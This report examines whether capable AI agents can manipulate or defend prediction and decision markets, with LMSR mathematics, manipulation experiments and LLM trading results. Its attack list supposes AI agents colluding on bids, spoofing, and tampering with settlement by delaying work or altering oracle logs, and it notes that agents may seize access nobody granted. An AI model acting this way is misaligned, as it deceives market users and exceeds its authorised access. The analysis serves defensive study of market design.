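# Can more capable AI agents exploit or defend market-based coordination?

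## How markets coordinate agents and where they can be attacked

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. When a contract that pays $1 trades at 70 cents, observers usually read the price as a 70 per cent chance of the event. A decision market is a set of such markets, one for each action an organisation could take, and the prices determine which action it takes. Auctions determine who gets a scarce resource or carries out a task. Economists have studied these mechanisms with human traders for decades. More recently, researchers have begun to run them with AI agents, meaning programs built on large language models (LLMs) that can gather information and place trades without a person approving each step.

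Anyone with a stake in the forecast or the decision has a reason to distort it. The skill that lets one agent distort a price may also let another notice the distortion and profit by trading against it, so greater capability does not obviously favour attackers or defenders. Which side benefits depends largely on which part of the market is attacked.

### Why a price can coordinate agents

Suppose a company runs several software agents and wants to know whether a server migration will finish by Friday. One agent reads the network tests, another manages the staff rota, and a third deals with the hardware supplier. They do not share their data. The company opens a market in a contract that pays $1 if the migration finishes in time, and the price starts at 50 cents. The agent with the test results has seen failures, so it sells, and the price falls to 35 cents. The rota agent has a reason to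 buy because it knows that an extra crew is coming, but it has also seen the heavy selling and must consider what the seller knew, so it buys only a little. The others react to that purchase, and trading stops when no agent's private knowledge gives it a reason to continue.

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) stresses that aggregating information is demanding, because each trader must infer what others know from how they act, while allowing for the inferences they are drawing about that trader.

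The company gets a forecast without collecting the test logs, the rota or the supplier's emails. The market also imposes some discipline, because an agent that keeps selling based on a bad analysis loses money to the agents that buy from it and has less to trade with the following week. The usual alternative for groups of LLMs is debate. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) contrasts debate, in which agents exchange arguments, with markets, in which they express their beliefs as trades. A persuasive debater can be wrong without any penalty.

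Markets with human traders have a good but uneven record of pooling information. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) cites some of the successes. Markets inside Hewlett-Packard beat the official sales forecasts six times out of eight, and the Iowa Electronic Markets, which forecast US presidential elections, were more accurate than major polls in 451 of 591 comparisons. But Galanis cites a 2021 analysis by Page and Siemroth of 664 experimental markets, in which prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of traders' private information. This is a large shortfall, because gathering private information is the main reason to run a market.

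### Contracts, scoring rules and the LMSR

The example uses a binary contract, which pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. A trader who cares only about expected profit and puts the probability at p will buy at prices below $p and sell at prices above it.

A conditional contract is a bet on one event given another. Suppose the company must choose between two migration plans. Hanson builds the bet "finishes by Friday, given plan 1" out of two ordinary assets. The trader acquires "pays $1 if the company picks plan 1 and finishes by Friday" and gives up "pays $1 if the company picks plan 1 and finishes after Friday". If the company picks plan 2, both assets are worthless and the bet is off. Dividing one price by another gives the conditional probability. If "picks plan 1" trades at 0.40 and "picks plan 1 and finishes by Friday" at 0.30, the market's estimate of the chance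 that plan 1 would finish by Friday is 0.30/0.40, or 75 per cent. A decision market compares that estimate with the one for plan 2.

Trading either kind of contract requires a willing partner. Most exchanges use an order book, a list of standing offers. In an example from *Designing Prediction Markets*, an online essay on the mechanics, one trader offers to buy 20 "yes" shares at $0.60 and another offers to sell 25 at $0.65. A newcomer who does not want to wait takes the best offer on the list. This works well when there are many traders, but in a thin market an agent with useful information may find nobody to trade with. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) summarises a theoretical obstacle as well, the no-trade theorem. According to the theorem, when traders can only win from each other, a rational trader should suspect that any willing partner knows something it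 does not, and decline to trade.

Hanson's solution starts from the proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which a forecaster expects to earn most by reporting the probability it believes. The logarithmic rule pays b log(r) plus a constant, where r is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred and b is a positive number that sets the scale. (Logarithms here are natural.) For a yes-or-no event, a forecaster who believes p and reports r expects

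b [p log r + (1 − p) log(1 − r)]

plus the constant. The slope of this expression with respect to r is b [p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r)], which is zero only at r = p. Shading the report in either direction lowers the expected payment.

A market scoring rule creates a market by letting anyone replace the current report. Each new reporter receives the score of the new report and pays the score of the old one, so under the logarithmic rule they net b log(r_new/r_old). When many agents report in sequence, the intermediate scores cancel, so the sponsor's total payment depends only on the first and last reports. The sponsor's subsidy also avoids the no-trade theorem, because it means traders as a group can profit.

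In practice traders buy and sell shares instead of filing reports. The logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR, is then an automated market maker that always quotes a price. Let q_i be the number of shares of outcome i that traders hold in total. The market maker keeps a running cost function,

C(q) = b log( Σ exp(q_i/b) ),

and charges C(after) − C(before) for any trade. The price of outcome i is the rate at which the cost rises as q_i rises:

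p_i = exp(q_i/b) / Σ exp(q_j/b).

Prices always sum to 1. Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, give the same formulas and call b the liquidity parameter. The larger b is, the more money it takes to move the price.

For example, if b = 100 and no shares of a yes-or-no contract have been sold, each side is priced at 0.50 and C = 100 log 2 = $69.31. An agent that believes the true probability is 0.70 buys 84.73 "yes" shares, which raises the "yes" price to 0.70. C rises to $120.40, so the agent pays $51.08, an average of about 60 cents a share because the price climbs as it buys. If the event happens, the shares pay $84.73 and the agent makes $33.65, which equals the scoring-rule payment, 100 log(0.70/0.50). If the event doesn't happen, the agent loses the $51.08.

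| Price after the trade | "Yes" shares bought | Cost | Profit if yes | Expected profit at a belief of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40.55 | $22.31 | $18.23 | $6.07 |
| 0.70 | 84.73 | $51.08 | $33.65 | $8.23 |
| 0.80 | 138.63 | $91.63 | $47.00 | $5.41 |

The agent does best to stop trading when the price reaches its own belief. If that belief is wrong and the true probability is 0.50, the same trade loses $8.72 on average. If prices start equal across m outcomes, the sponsor can lose at most b log m, which is $69.31 here. Chen and Pennock call the choice of b "more art than science", because a few shares swing the price wildly if b is too small, and heavy trading barely shifts it if b is too large.

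Hanson proved that under the LMSR, a bet on "finishes in time, given plan 1" leaves the price of "picks plan 1" unchanged, so an agent can bet on how a plan will turn out without shifting the odds on which plan the company will choose. He also proved that with three or more outcomes, no other market scoring rule has this property. Honest trading is the best strategy for an agent that trades only once. Chen and Pennock note that an agent that can trade again may do better by first trading against its own beliefs to mislead the others, then profiting from their mistakes.

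### Markets among AI agents

Software agents can use markets to divide up tasks by bidding, make forecasts, choose between actions and trade with each other on their users' behalf. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, describes several hypothetical cases. In one, a robot pays a nearby robot to do a job, and the second robot pays an online agent for advice on whether the price is fair. In another, two personal assistants want the same holiday booking, and the one whose user cares less gives way in return for a payment it can spend on a later request.

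They call a set of linked digital markets of this kind a "sandbox economy" and emphasise one design choice, its permeability, which is how much events inside it affect the human economy and vice versa. They expect a highly permeable version to emerge by accident unless people deliberately build something else. Agents are already gaining access to the human economy. Galanis notes that Robinhood, a large US retail trading platform, announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts.

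Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has proposed something closer to forecasting. Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024) quotes him defining it as starting from a fact you want to know, then designing a market to get that information from its participants. He argues that small markets tend to fail because no human expert will study a question for a few hundred dollars of profit, whereas AI traders might give fairly good answers with $10 of volume. In 2026, according to the news site ForkLog, he argued that limits on human attention had held back prediction and decision markets and that LLMs remove those limits.

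The LMSR formulas allow a rough check on the $10 market. With b = 10, a yes-or-no question costs its sponsor at most $6.93, so a sponsor could afford to ask thousands. But moving the price from 0.50 to 0.70 costs a trader only $5.11. A smaller subsidy makes the price easier for anyone to move, including manipulators, unless other traders are ready to move it back.

Early experiments have tried using markets to get better answers from models. *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) had LLM agents trade probabilistic beliefs until they converged, and reported accuracy up to 10% higher than single-shot baselines, in which the model answers once. This is a weak comparison, since any method with several rounds might improve accuracy.

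Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the most extensive warning in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report sponsored by the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research charity. They sort the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination (agents fail to cooperate although they share a goal), conflict (they fail because their goals differ) and collusion (they cooperate where they should compete, as in markets). They also argue that making each agent faithful to its own user does not prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge. The foundation said in *New Report* (2025), its announcement of the work, that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged.

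### Points of attack

Manipulation means trading, messaging or acting to make a price, decision or settlement differ from what honest information would produce. An attacker could try this in five places in the migration market.

- The price. An agent that wants managers to believe the migration is on schedule buys "yes" shares it considers overpriced. It pays for this if others correct the price or the contract pays nothing.
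- Other traders' beliefs. It posts a false message about the test results, or places orders it intends to cancel so that others misread demand (spoofing). The victims then move the price with their own money.
- Competition between traders. Two agents that should bid against each other for the migration work both learn to keep their bids high, with or without an explicit agreement.
- The decision. If prices determine which plan the company adopts, an agent can trade to get a plan adopted. Brown and McCormick cite a result by Othman and Sandholm that in certain decision markets even a fully informed trader with no outside stake can gain by causing the worse option to win. The problem also touches futarchy, Hanson's proposal to choose policies by decision markets on an agreed measure of welfare.
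- The settlement. An agent holding "no" shares delays the migration itself, or alters the log that the oracle (the data source or judge that decides which contracts pay) will read on Friday.

Real attacks can combine these. A false message is more convincing if the price has just moved in the same direction, and a trader who can delay the migration may first buy "no" shares cheaply from agents who think it is on track.

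### Capability and other sources of power

Arguments about "more capable agents" in markets often conflate four advantages. Capability, in the narrow sense, is an agent's general skill as measured by benchmarks. Capital is the money it can put at risk, speed is how quickly it can act on news, and access is what it can do outside the market, such as logging in to the servers.

In the LMSR example, two agents both put the probability of an event at 0.70, but one has only $5. That agent can push the price no further than about 0.524, and if the event happens it makes $4.76 while the richer agent makes $33.65, even though their forecasts were equally good. Trading profit depends on position size, timing and appetite for risk as well as accuracy, which is why *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) relies on the Brier score, a proper scoring rule based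 on the squared gap between forecast and outcome. Both agents receive the same Brier score, (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09.

Fast agents can do damage without being very intelligent. Tomašev and colleagues cite the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse usually attributed to automated trading, and note that high-frequency trading algorithms are far simpler than the AI agents they have in mind. Access can matter even more. A mediocre agent with an administrator's password can delay the migration past Friday, which even a brilliant forecaster can't do without the password.

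Isolating the effect of capability therefore requires settings where the other advantages are roughly equal. Galanis comes close to this. He puts different models into the same kind of market, tells each trader how far its possible trades would move the price, and ranks the models by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten sets of tests. But the index does not specifically test reasoning about what other traders know, so a model that scores high may not be skilled in a market.

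Over longer periods, the advantages reinforce one another. A better forecaster accumulates capital, and an agent skilled at hacking can gain access nobody gave it. Hammond and colleagues add that software is easy to duplicate, so an operator with enough computing power can run thousands of copies of a capable agent, whereas a human firm would have to hire more people.

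## Pushing a price with trades, and who pushes it back

The most direct way to distort a price is to trade at a loss. Suppose that in the migration market, again with b = 100, the price and the true chance of finishing by Friday are both 0.50. An agent that wants the managers to expect success can push the price to 0.80 by buying 138.63 "yes" shares for $91.63. The shares have a 50% chance of paying out, so they return $69.31 on average, and the agent expects to lose about $22.31.

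Another agent that knows the true chance is 0.50 can now buy 138.63 "no" shares for $47.00 and bring the price back to 0.50. Those shares also return $69.31 on average, so this corrector expects to gain the $22.31 that the manipulator expects to lose. The sponsor breaks even because the price is back where it started.

### How the cost grows with the push

When the true probability is p and a manipulator moves the price from p to r, its expected loss is

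b [ p log(p/r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − r)) ].

Statisticians call the part in brackets the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. With p = 0.50 and b = 100 it gives these figures:

| Price after the push | Manipulator pays | Manipulator's expected loss (corrector's expected gain) | Corrector pays to restore 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | $10.54 | $0.50 | $9.53 |
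| 0.60 | $22.31 | $2.04 | $18.23 |
| 0.70 | $51.08 | $8.72 | $33.65 |
| 0.80 | $91.63 | $22.31 | $47.00 |
| 0.90 | $160.94 | $51.08 | $58.78 |

Small price distortions are cheap to create, and traders have little incentive to correct them. A 30-point push is six times as large as a 5-point push but costs the manipulator about 44 times as much in expectation. A trader who reverses the 30-point push earns an expected 47 per cent on the money staked. Reversing the 5-point push earns an expected return of only about 5 per cent, on a bet that is nearly a coin toss and ties up the stake until settlement.

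Splitting the purchase into smaller orders may make it less conspicuous but doesn't lower its cost, which under the LMSR depends only on the starting and ending prices. The cost is also the same whether the false price is corrected after a minute or a month, so a push shortly before the managers look at the price may be enough. If correctors respond at once, the manipulator has to keep paying. Restoring the price to 0.80 after each correction, for ten pushes in all, would take $916 up front and lose an expected $223. This would still be worthwhile for an agent that gains $1,000 when the managers believe the false price.

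### Why a manipulator might improve accuracy

Better-informed traders can earn the money a manipulator is willing to lose. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, formalized this using a model based on the economist Albert Kyle's, in which some traders know something about an asset's value and others, called noise traders, buy and sell for unrelated reasons. Nobody can tell who placed which order, so the price responds to the total. Hanson and Oprea added a manipulator that cares about its trading profit but also incurs a penalty that grows with the square of the gap between the price and its own target. The other traders don't know this target.

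In this model the average target doesn't affect prices. If everyone expects the migration team to push the price up by about 10 points, they discount its buying by that much, and only the unexpected part of the push moves the price. The unexpected part acts like noise. Hanson and Oprea showed that more of it (a higher variance of the target) can make prices more accurate on average, because it makes informed trading more profitable, which gives traders a reason to become informed.

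The argument depends on the last step. In the simplest Kyle-style model, with a single informed trader whose information is fixed, doubling the noise doubles that trader's orders and expected profit, but the price is exactly as accurate as before. Accuracy improves only if the extra profit leads someone to gather more information.

In *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered a sceptic of prediction markets by separating two claims that people tend to confuse. A manipulator who buys raises the price if everyone else's behaviour is held fixed. But the possibility of manipulation makes the price more accurate on average, across everything a manipulator might want and everything traders might know. Hanson added that this "isn't an absolute guarantee". The average also offers limited assurance to managers who consult the market only once, while someone is distorting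 it.

### What happens without each assumption

The argument holds only if rivals can become informed and have enough capital, and if traders generally know that manipulators may be present. Hanson and Oprea (2004) stated some of this explicitly in *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy*, the working version of the article. Their traders are risk-neutral, can put effort into gathering information, and are uncertain about the manipulator.

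If no rival trader already knows how the network tests went, a manipulated price may go uncorrected. Correcting the push to 0.80 earns $22.31, so nobody will investigate if finding out the test results takes $30 worth of effort. A sponsor who sets b at 10 to save money cuts that profit to $2.23. The manipulator's losses are then too small to attract other traders, and the price stays wrong.

An agent needs capital to correct a price, even when it knows what the price should be. With $5, it can lower the price from 0.80 only to about 0.76. Ten such agents could together correct the price fully, but only if each staked nearly all its money on a coin toss. Risk-neutral traders would do this, but cautious ones would stop before the price was fully corrected.

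Awareness is the most delicate condition. Suppose the price jumps from 0.50 to 0.80, and traders think it equally likely that the buyer had real information, which would make 0.80 right, or was a manipulator, which would make 0.50 right. Their best estimate is 0.65, so they sell until the price falls to 0.65. If the buyer was a manipulator, half the distortion remains. Traders who suspected nothing would leave the price at 0.80. Traders who were certain the buyer was a manipulator would push it back to 0.50, but they would also do this if the buyer were an insider who had seen the test results. A reader of Hanson's post asked how an insider could prove it was not a manipulator. It is hard to see how it could if nobody else can check its information.

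Suspicion also affects the people who use the price. In an experiment reported in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2022), human managers made too little use of the information in prices when manipulators were in the market. Suspicion alone led them to choose worse policies, even when no manipulation took place. Hanson and Oprea's model concerns the accuracy of the price, but an accurate price does little good if managers ignore it.

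### Laboratory markets

*Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) summarises a 2006 experiment in which Hanson, Oprea and the economist David Porter tested the idea. Traders bought and sold an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half of them learned one amount it would not pay and the other half learned the other, so together they had enough information to work out the payout. In some sessions the experimenters paid certain traders a bonus that rose with the median trading price. The other traders knew that the bonus rewarded higher prices and allowed for it, and the manipulation failed. This fits the theory well, but it was an easy case because the other traders knew the direction of the manipulation.

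In *Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues tested whether manipulators could fool people who only watched the market. The asset was worth either 0 or 100, and each trader received a hint that was right two times out of three. The observers, who had no hints, guessed the value from the prices. Manipulators earned a bonus for every observer who guessed a particular value. They tried to move prices, but the researchers found no evidence that observers became less accurate. Deck and colleagues point to a weakness in both experiments, which is that manipulators bore their own trading losses, so each would have preferred to let the others make the losing trades.

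Deck and colleagues removed that restraint. Eight traders, each given 300 units of experimental money per round, spent 20 rounds trading an asset worth either 0 or 100, again with hints that were right two-thirds of the time. If six of the eight hints favoured 100, a market that combined them perfectly would have priced the asset at 94.1. Forecasters watched the trading and divided a budget between the two outcomes under a proper scoring rule, so their choices also revealed how confident they were. In the manipulation session, a manipulator who had plenty of cash and knew the asset's true value took part in 16 of the 20 rounds. The manipulator's pay depended only on how much money the forecasters put on the wrong outcome, so trading losses did not reduce it.

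These manipulators stopped the market from combining the hints, and they misled the forecasters. But outstanding offers to buy and sell stayed informative, because the manipulators mainly influenced completed trades. The researchers deliberately designed the experiment to favour the manipulators. They also ran only one session of each kind, so the result may partly reflect the particular traders who took part. Still, the experiment shows what happens when an attacker has plenty of money and doesn't care about losses, which the earlier experiments avoided testing.

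A trader does not need skill to move prices either. Deck and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Veiga and Vorsatz (2010) added a simple robot that bought early and sold late whatever the price. When the asset was worth little and some human traders knew its value, the robot could raise average prices, though it had no significant effect on the final price. The robot made a profit, while both informed and uninformed humans lost money.

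### Attacks on political markets

Most cases outside the laboratory come from politics. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) studies three settings over more than a century. Its most detailed evidence comes from TradeSports, an online exchange whose main contract on the 2004 US presidential election attracted more than $15 million in trades. On 15 October, the price of a George W. Bush victory fell from 54 to 10 within three minutes, and the exchange confirmed that one investor's trades caused it. A month earlier, the price had dropped 13 points in 14 minutes.

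In both episodes, trading volume was about a hundred times normal and the price returned to its earlier level within an hour. In the October attack, the cumulative return was statistically indistinguishable from zero five minutes after the selling began. The September effect lasted about 45 minutes. If the October seller had bought its contracts back immediately, it would have lost over a tenth of its investment.

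Even so, Rhode and Strumpf declined to call the attacks failures. The October attack took about $20,000, and newspapers reported it widely. A full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal*, which covered the story, would have cost ten times as much. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), who studied individual trades in the 2012 presidential market on the exchange Intrade, likewise note that manipulating such small markets is cheap compared with a national campaign.

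Rhode and Strumpf also examined the betting markets that ran in New York from 1880 to 1944. In 1916 bettors staked $158 million in year-2000 dollars, more than twice what the campaigns spent. Party operatives bet openly, and their rivals often accused them of doing it to make a candidate look strong. Prices returned close to their earlier levels within days of these alleged attacks. In 2000 Rhode and Strumpf carried out their own attacks on the Iowa Electronic Markets, placing random bets that amounted to about 2 per cent of all trading. Prices typically reverted within hours.

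### Random shocks in 817 markets

Historical attacks are hard to interpret because nobody knows what the price would have been without them. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) addresses this with a randomised experiment on Manifold, a platform where users trade in a currency called Mana, which at the time they could convert into donations to charity. Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi selected 817 yes-or-no markets and randomly assigned each to a bet that raised the price by 5 points, a bet that lowered it by 5 points, or no bet.

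The bets opened a 10-point gap between the two groups that received them. The gap was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days, and 5.6 after 60 days, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points. Traders did most of their pushing back early and then largely stopped.

Markets whose questions also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, reversed 47 per cent of the push within a week, against 23 per cent for the rest. Markets with an above-median number of traders reversed 33 per cent, against 17 per cent for the others. Neither difference is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and the busier markets may have differed in other ways too. But both fit the model that Rasooly and Rozzi had developed beforehand. In its baseline simulation, 11 cautious traders with modest funds and widely spread opinions reverse only about 40 per cent of a 5-point push, however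 long they have. If traders adopt the market price as their own belief, they reverse none of it. An independent estimate, such as the one on Metaculus, gives them another basis for their beliefs.

When Manifold introduced markets in a currency redeemable for dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test in 110 of them, moving each price by 4 points with a bet that cost $15.72 on average. Prices seemed to revert somewhat faster than in the main experiment, though the sample is too small to be sure. On every day measured, the markets they had pushed up still traded above those they had pushed down, so the persistence in the main experiment was not just a product of play money.

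The size of the attacks may explain why these findings differ from the rapid recoveries on TradeSports. To keep within their budget, Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market that would cost more than 200 Mana, or $2, to move by 5 points. At even odds, the most a corrector could expect to earn by reversing such a push was roughly 10 cents. The October 2004 attack was much easier to notice and more profitable to reverse. In LMSR markets of equal depth, reversing its fall from 54 to 10 would be worth about 120 times as much as reversing a 5-point push from 50. Traders are also more likely to believe a 5-point change than a sudden collapse with no news behind it.

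Many people were also following the presidential race and could compare the price with polls, whereas the average market in the Manifold sample had 27 traders. Rhode and Strumpf made only 15 bets in Iowa, on two linked markets, so they could easily have missed a small lasting effect that would show up across 817 markets. In the laboratory experiments, manipulators failed when they paid for their own losses and succeeded when they didn't.

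Rasooly and Rozzi think their experiment understates the danger because they placed only one bet in each market, always of the same size. A real manipulator could return repeatedly and vary its bets.

### A large biased trader among followers

None of these studies systematically varied the manipulator's share of the market's money. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) did so with an agent-based model, a simulation in which many simple traders follow set rules. In each of 100 rounds, 100 traders receive noisy signals about the true state of an election, update their beliefs, and order as many shares as suit their budget and appetite for risk. The model then adds a "whale", a trader with a very large budget and a fixed opinion, which values the contract at 0.60 when the expected true value is 0.50.

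They also derived a formula for where the price settles. Traders with logarithmic utility, a standard way to represent caution about risk, order shares roughly in proportion to their budget times the gap between their belief and the price. Let k be the whale's share of all capital, W its valuation, p the true value and m the price. Buying and selling balance when

(1 − k)(p − m) + k(W − m) = 0, so that m − p = k(W − p).

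The price error equals the whale's share of the capital times its own error. In the simulations, the whale needed about 40 per cent of all capital to cause meaningful error, which made it roughly 67 times as rich as the average trader. By the formula, a whale that size whose estimate was off by 10 points would move the price only 4 points, from 0.50 to 0.54. Smaller shares also move the price, and the same whale with 10 per cent of the capital would shift it by 1 point. The 40 per cent figure is probably where the effect stands out from the simulation's ordinary noise. A whale that insisted on 0.90 would need only 10 per cent of the capital to move the price 4 points.

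Smart and colleagues also let traders herd, meaning that each gives some weight h to the current price when forming its belief. Adding this to the balance condition, and leaving aside traders' reluctance to update, gives

m − p = k(W − p) / [k + (1 − k)(1 − h)].

If everyone else gives equal weight to the price and to their own information, a whale with 30 per cent of the capital has as much influence as one with 46 per cent would otherwise have. In the simulations, mild and moderate herding barely changed how quickly the price recovered, but traders who relied entirely on the price slowed the recovery and made the price oscillate.

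Well-informed traders earned more when the whale was present, which is the incentive central to Hanson and Oprea's argument. But each simulated trader's expertise is fixed, so the simulation leaves out the process that is supposed to make manipulation beneficial, in which traders respond to higher profits by learning more. The simulation also matches orders directly instead of using an automated market maker, and its traders ignore their own effect on the price, so the 40 per cent figure should not be applied to a real exchange.

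### The election bets of 2024

In October 2024 a French national used Polymarket, a large exchange that runs on cryptocurrency, to bet $45 million on Donald Trump's victory. Smart and colleagues write that the bet temporarily raised Trump's odds there. Such a bet was impossible on older academic exchanges, which limited each trader to a few thousand dollars at most. Polymarket had no binding limit and let people trade under pseudonyms.

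Smart and colleagues estimate that the money in election markets that year was in the hundreds of millions of dollars. If the total was, say, $300 million, the bettor's $45 million was 15 per cent of it. If he put Trump's chances 20 points higher than everyone else did, the formula from Smart and colleagues implies that his money would shift the price by 3 points. This is only a rough guide, since a fast purchase can move a price much further for a few hours.

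None of this establishes manipulation, which depends on the bettor's intent. Knowledge Problem's blog post *Deep-pocketed Manipulators Are a Prediction Market's Friend* discusses how hard it is to tell a manipulator from a rich trader with a very different estimate. Both buy heavily and move the price. Trump's victory doesn't settle the question, because the bets would have paid the same whatever the motive.

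The size of the Polymarket bets shows that the bettor was rich and either confident or keen to appear so. The way someone trades can be more revealing. A trader who thinks a contract is underpriced has reason to spread out orders and keep quiet, so as to buy at a low price, while one who wants others to see a higher price has reason to buy quickly and conspicuously, and to buy again once the price falls back. By that standard, the TradeSports seller of October 2004, who drove the price from 54 to 10 within moments, looks much more like a manipulator.

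### What AI correctors could change

AI traders could help most by lowering the cost of becoming informed. No person will research an obscure question for an expected profit of 10 cents, but an AI agent might if the computing costs less than that. It could also watch thousands of quiet markets at once, the kind where Rasooly and Rozzi saw the least correction. And it could form an estimate before looking at the price, giving other traders the kind of independent reference that Metaculus seems to have provided. All of this assumes that the agents forecast well and don't all make the same mistakes.

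Automation alone is evidently not enough to correct distorted prices. Bots that looked for mispriced contracts already did a large part of the trading on Manifold during the experiment, yet much of the distortion remained. Those bots dated from 2023 and 2024, so their record provides little evidence about the agents of 2026.

Some conditions for correcting a price don't depend on the corrector's skill. Any corrector needs $47 to return the price from 0.80 to 0.50, and that money stays tied up until settlement. Adding traders helped in Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations because each one brought its own funds, but a thousand copies of an agent that share one account add no money. The sponsor's choice of b limits what a correction can earn. A capable corrector also can't deduce a fact that only one trader has seen, so it may still have to guess whether a large buyer is an insider or a manipulator.

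Manipulators can use the same technology, and a capable one could keep its pushes small enough to be believable and spread them over many markets. In the LMSR example, moving six separate markets by 5 points each costs an expected $3.02 in total, compared with $22.31 for moving one market by 30. Faster correction would not have undone the attack of October 2004, because newspapers reported the fall even though the price recovered within minutes.

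## Whether more capable AI traders make prices more accurate

A trader trying to correct a manipulated price has to decide whether the price moved because another trader knew something or because that trader wanted to move it. An agent that can't work out what honest trades imply has little chance of recognising dishonest ones. Galanis tested how well AI agents interpret honest trades in a large set of small prediction markets, where each agent knew some of the facts and had to infer the rest from the others' trades. He told every agent to maximise its own profit and assigned none to manipulate the price.

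### Three traders with scattered facts

In each market, three agents traded on whether a company's profits would exceed 1 million next quarter. The answer depended on three facts, A, B and C, such as whether sales in a certain country had passed 1 million. Each fact was equally likely to be true or false. All the agents knew the rule that determined the answer from the facts. Each saw only one or two of the facts, but together they always had enough information to work out the answer. They traded in a fixed order for three, six or nine rounds. Each started with £1,000, and the LMSR had the same depth as the b = 100 market in the example above.

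Galanis changed the rule and the facts to create four versions: Easy, Medium, Hard and Very Hard. He also varied the number of rounds, the starting price, whether agents could post public comments, and whether he instructed them to consider only the current round or all their future trades as well. Twelve teams played every combination. Eight teams were three copies of one model, from the small open model gemma3:4b to Gemini 3 Flash, and the other four mixed different models.

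The first wave, in January 2026, had 1,772 markets. Before trading in the second wave of 1,728, the agents read a summary of what had and hadn't worked in the first. In April, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then among the most capable models available.

A 2012 theorem by the economist Michael Ostrovsky implies that fully rational traders would bring the price to the right answer in all four versions, whatever the starting price and whether or not they talk to each other. If the price ends up elsewhere, the traders' reasoning is the likely cause.

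### What each trader has to infer

In the Easy version, the answer is yes if at least two of the three facts are true, and in the markets Galanis ran, all three were. Trader 1 sees that A is true. The answer will be yes unless B and C are both false, so trader 1 moves the price to 0.75. Trader 2 sees that B is true and infers from the price that A is too. If A were false, a yes would require both B and C to be true, and trader 1 would have moved the price to 0.25. Trader 2 now knows that two facts are true and moves the price to 1, which leaves trader 3 nothing to correct.

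In the Very Hard version, the answer is yes only if exactly two of the three facts are true. Trader 1 sees B and C, trader 2 sees A and C, and trader 3 sees A and B. All three facts are again true, so the right answer is no.

Trader 1 sees that B and C are true. The answer is yes if A is false and no if A is true, so it sets the price at 0.50. It would have set the price at 0 if B and C had both been false, so everyone can now infer that at least one of them is true. Trader 2 already knew that C was true, so it learns nothing from this. It also sees two true facts and leaves the price at 0.50.

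Trader 3 sees that A and B are true and must work out C from two trades that ended at the same price. If C were false, trader 2 would have seen this, and would have known from trader 1's price that B and C were not both false, so B had to be true. With A and B true and C false, trader 2 would have moved the price to 1. Trader 2 instead left the price at 0.50, so C must be true, and trader 3 should move the price to 0.

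This is a version of a well-known logic puzzle in which people can see each other's dirty faces but not their own. When Galanis asked the first-wave models about the puzzle separately, they described it fairly accurately. As far as he could tell from their written reasoning, none of them recognised it in the market.

### How often the markets found the answer

The median market in the first wave put a probability of 0.91 on the right answer, but results varied sharply with difficulty. The last two columns of the table give the share of markets whose final price was within 0.1 of the truth.

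| Version | Median probability on the right answer, first wave | Near the truth, four most capable first-wave teams | Near the truth, April frontier teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | almost 1 | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | almost 1 | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 0.73 | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very Hard | 0.50 | 22.2% | 16.7% |

Galanis compares this with experiments on people, who rarely manage more than two steps of reasoning about what others think. He did not run the same markets with human traders, so the comparison is loose.

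Medians also hide the worst failures. Galanis scored each market by its log error, minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. A price of 0.5 for the right answer scores 0.69, and a price very close to zero can score above 30. In the first wave, the median log error was 0.089 but the mean was 5.18, because a minority of markets priced the right answer very close to zero.

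Among the first-wave teams, higher capability scores reduced errors in the least accurate markets, which lowered the mean error, but had no detectable effect on the median market. The teams' average scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index ranged from 7 to 46. Galanis estimates that going from the lowest-scoring team to the highest would cut the mean log error by 8.6.

The April results in the Very Hard version follow the same pattern. Among all twelve first-wave teams, 30.3 per cent of these markets were confidently wrong, with a final price more than 0.9 away from the truth, and 37.6 per cent ended close to 0.5. Among the frontier teams, 10.4 per cent were confidently wrong, but 66.0 per cent ended close to 0.5, where a manager would learn nothing from the price. The share that reached the right answer was similar, at 18.7 per cent for the first wave and 16.7 per cent for the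 frontier teams.

In this version, each trader would also estimate the probability at 0.5 if it ignored the other trades, because it sees two true facts and the third is equally likely to be true or false. The frontier models' prices look like those of agents that use their own information correctly but learn little from other traders' trades. Their perfect score in the Medium version fits this. The answer there is yes only if all three facts are true, and trader 3, which always trades last, can see that its own fact is false, so it can set the right price without interpreting the other trades. The Easy and Hard versions require some inference, and the frontier models did better on them than their predecessors but still failed in about a fifth of Easy markets and half of Hard ones.

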